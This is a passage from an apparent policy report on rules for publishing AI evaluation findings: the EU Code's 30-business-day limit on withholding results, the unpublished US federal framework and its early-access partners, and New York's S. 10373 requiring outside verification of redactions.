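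The EU Code also prohibits disclosure policies that let a developer block independent evaluators from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. Six weeks is enough time for most classifier updates but perhaps not for building a new kind of defence, so the exception will probably matter most for the worst findings. Evaluators could still publish the result and the date of their report while withholding the method.

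The federal tests are less transparent. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to the voluntary framework, but the administration does not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds or which trusted partners get early access. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. The case for hiding the list of partners is weaker, since early access to a powerful model could give those partners an advantage over competitors.

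Redaction works only if somebody can check that a company is hiding dangerous details and not just embarrassing ones. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May 2026, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would read the unredacted documents, assess whether each redaction was justified and publish a summary within 60 days of finishing. Developers could not make payment depend on the result. Until 2029 they could choose any verifier if neither party had a financial stake in the other, and after that they would have to choose a state-accredited one.
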